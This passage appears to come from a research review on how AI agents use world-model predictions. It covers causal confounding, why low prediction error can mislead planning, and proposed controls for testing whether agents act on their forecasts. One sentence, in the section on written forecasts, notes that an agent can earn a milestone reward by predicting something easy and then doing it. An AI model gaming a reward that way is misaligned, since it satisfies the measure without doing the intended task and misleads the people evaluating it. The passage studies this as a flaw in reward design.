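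These results probably overstate the difficulty. In the procedure the researchers describe, each test uses one of the agent's limited steps, so an agent that tests every action can take only about half as many real actions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake did rise, from 77% to 89%.

### Predicting what an action causes

A predictor can be accurate about recorded behaviour but wrong about the effects of an agent's own actions. Suppose a game's recordings come from players who open a chest only after its latch clicks twice, which is an imperfect sign that it is unlocked. About 94% of the chests they try are unlocked. A predictor that receives the players' actions but not the clicks will learn that opening a chest works 94% of the time. An agent that relies on this prediction and opens chests at random will find half of them locked. More recordings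 of the same players would not correct the error.

In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) show mathematically that this kind of error can persist however well a model fits its recordings, and that it can spread when one part of a system affects another. They also tested several sources of predictions on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The agent completed 41.8% of them with no world model and 37.3% with a model that predicted from recorded sequences. When given the true causal structure of the environment, it completed 42.5%, only one task more than with no model.

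Song and Cai's own system reached 49.6%. It infers which parts of the environment affect which others, checks whether an action's prerequisites are in place, and has the agent revise actions that fail the check. The checks may have helped as much as the predictions. In a customer-service test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the same causal information. Song and Cai caution that most of these comparisons are diagnostic and not precise rankings, but the customer-service result illustrates how an agent can have useful information and fail to act on it.

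### Why accuracy and success can separate

Better prediction doesn't always lead to better action. The simplest reason is that many prediction errors don't affect the task. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes a small grid world in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal, while irrelevant objects move about. The researchers added errors either to the facts the task depends on or to the irrelevant ones. Two predictors had total errors within 1% of each other, but a planner using one succeeded 97% of the time and a planner using the other 37%. Across 55 predictors, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant facts.

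That second figure comes mostly from predictors with artificial errors. Seven of the 55 predictors learned from data, and neither measure ranked those seven reliably. A separate predictor was trained only on random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average error was low, but it predicted that picking up the key would fail, and the planner never reached the goal.

Errors can also differ in whether they affect the comparison between actions. Suppose three actions would lead to results of 1, 2 and 3, and higher is better. A predictor that gives 6, 7 and 8 has a large error but ranks the actions correctly. One that gives 2 for each has a small error but is useless for choosing. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the average squared error accordingly. If p_j is the predicted result of action j, z_j is the actual result, and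 p̄ and z̄ are their averages over K actions, then

(1/K) Σ (p_j − z_j)² = (p̄ − z̄)² + (1/K) Σ ((p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄))².

The first term on the right is the error shared by all the actions, and the second is the error in the differences between them. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences gave a better ranking of the actions than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

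The shared error can be harmful. If the goal is a result of exactly 2, an agent using the predictor that gives 6, 7 and 8 will choose the first action when it should choose the second. In a separate test with another model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks.

Even with perfect predictions, an agent can choose bad actions if its planner ranks them poorly. Min and colleagues replaced the predicted outcomes with the actual ones and had the planner rank the actions again. For a task with a jointed arm, the correlation between its ranking and the true one rose from 0.46 to 0.98, so inaccurate predictions had been the main problem. For a task with a cube, the ranking stayed close to random, because the planner ranked actions by how close the outcome's code was to the goal's code, which in this task had little to do with whether the cube was close to its target.

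It also matters which states a predictor gets right. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reports experiments in which success had almost no correlation (0.02) with the usual measure of prediction error, but a correlation of 0.62 with accuracy on the states the planner could reach.

An agent may also succeed without relying on long predictions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agents could earn high rewards even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. Training for a particular task may have given them shortcuts that don't need accurate rollouts.

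Finally, an agent may write a prediction that has no effect on its choice, as in the game with the apple and the microwave. In *Internalizing the Future*, agents trained on examples of written forecasts learned the right format but did not predict accurately. The researchers therefore added rewards for naming milestones that later occurred and for giving a calibrated probability of success. These rewards discourage invented forecasts, but an agent can earn the milestone reward by predicting something easy and then doing it.

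### Controls for whether an agent uses its predictions

If an agent relies on its predictions, its mistakes should be the ones its wrong predictions would lead to. A tester can save a text game, ask one copy of the agent what each command would do, and let another copy act from the same point. Suppose the agent wrongly predicts that a locked chest will open. If it relies on that prediction, it should try the lid instead of looking for a key. Correct predictions are less informative, because an agent with good habits and no predictions might make the same choice.

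When an agent writes its predictions down, a tester can change one just before the agent chooses an action. If the agent uses its predictions, changing "the lid will stay shut" to "the lid will open" should affect what it does next. To check whether the agent is just reacting to altered text, the tester can also change a prediction about a lamp that has nothing to do with the task, which should not affect the agent's choice. For predictions that exist only in a network's activations, testers can use interventions like those in the Sokoban studies.

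Giving an agent predictions can show why it performs poorly. With the same number of real actions allowed each time, the tester would compare the agent's success with no predictions, its own predictions, correct predictions for the moves it is considering, and correct predictions for unrelated moves. If only the relevant correct predictions help, the agent needs to predict better. If even those don't help, the fault is in how it plans or judges outcomes. Any gain from the unrelated predictions must come from something other than their content, such as extra time to reason.

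After a model is trained to predict a game, it may play better because it learned the game's rules or because it improved generally, for example by giving fewer invalid commands or repeating fewer cycles of actions. Training experiments need a control to separate these effects. Researchers could make two versions of a game with opposite rules, so that turning a key to the left unlocks chests in one and locks them in the other. They would train a separate copy of the model to predict each version, then have both copies play both versions without telling them which rule applies. General improvement would help a copy equally in either version. If a copy's predictions guide its actions, it should do better in the version it learned to predict.
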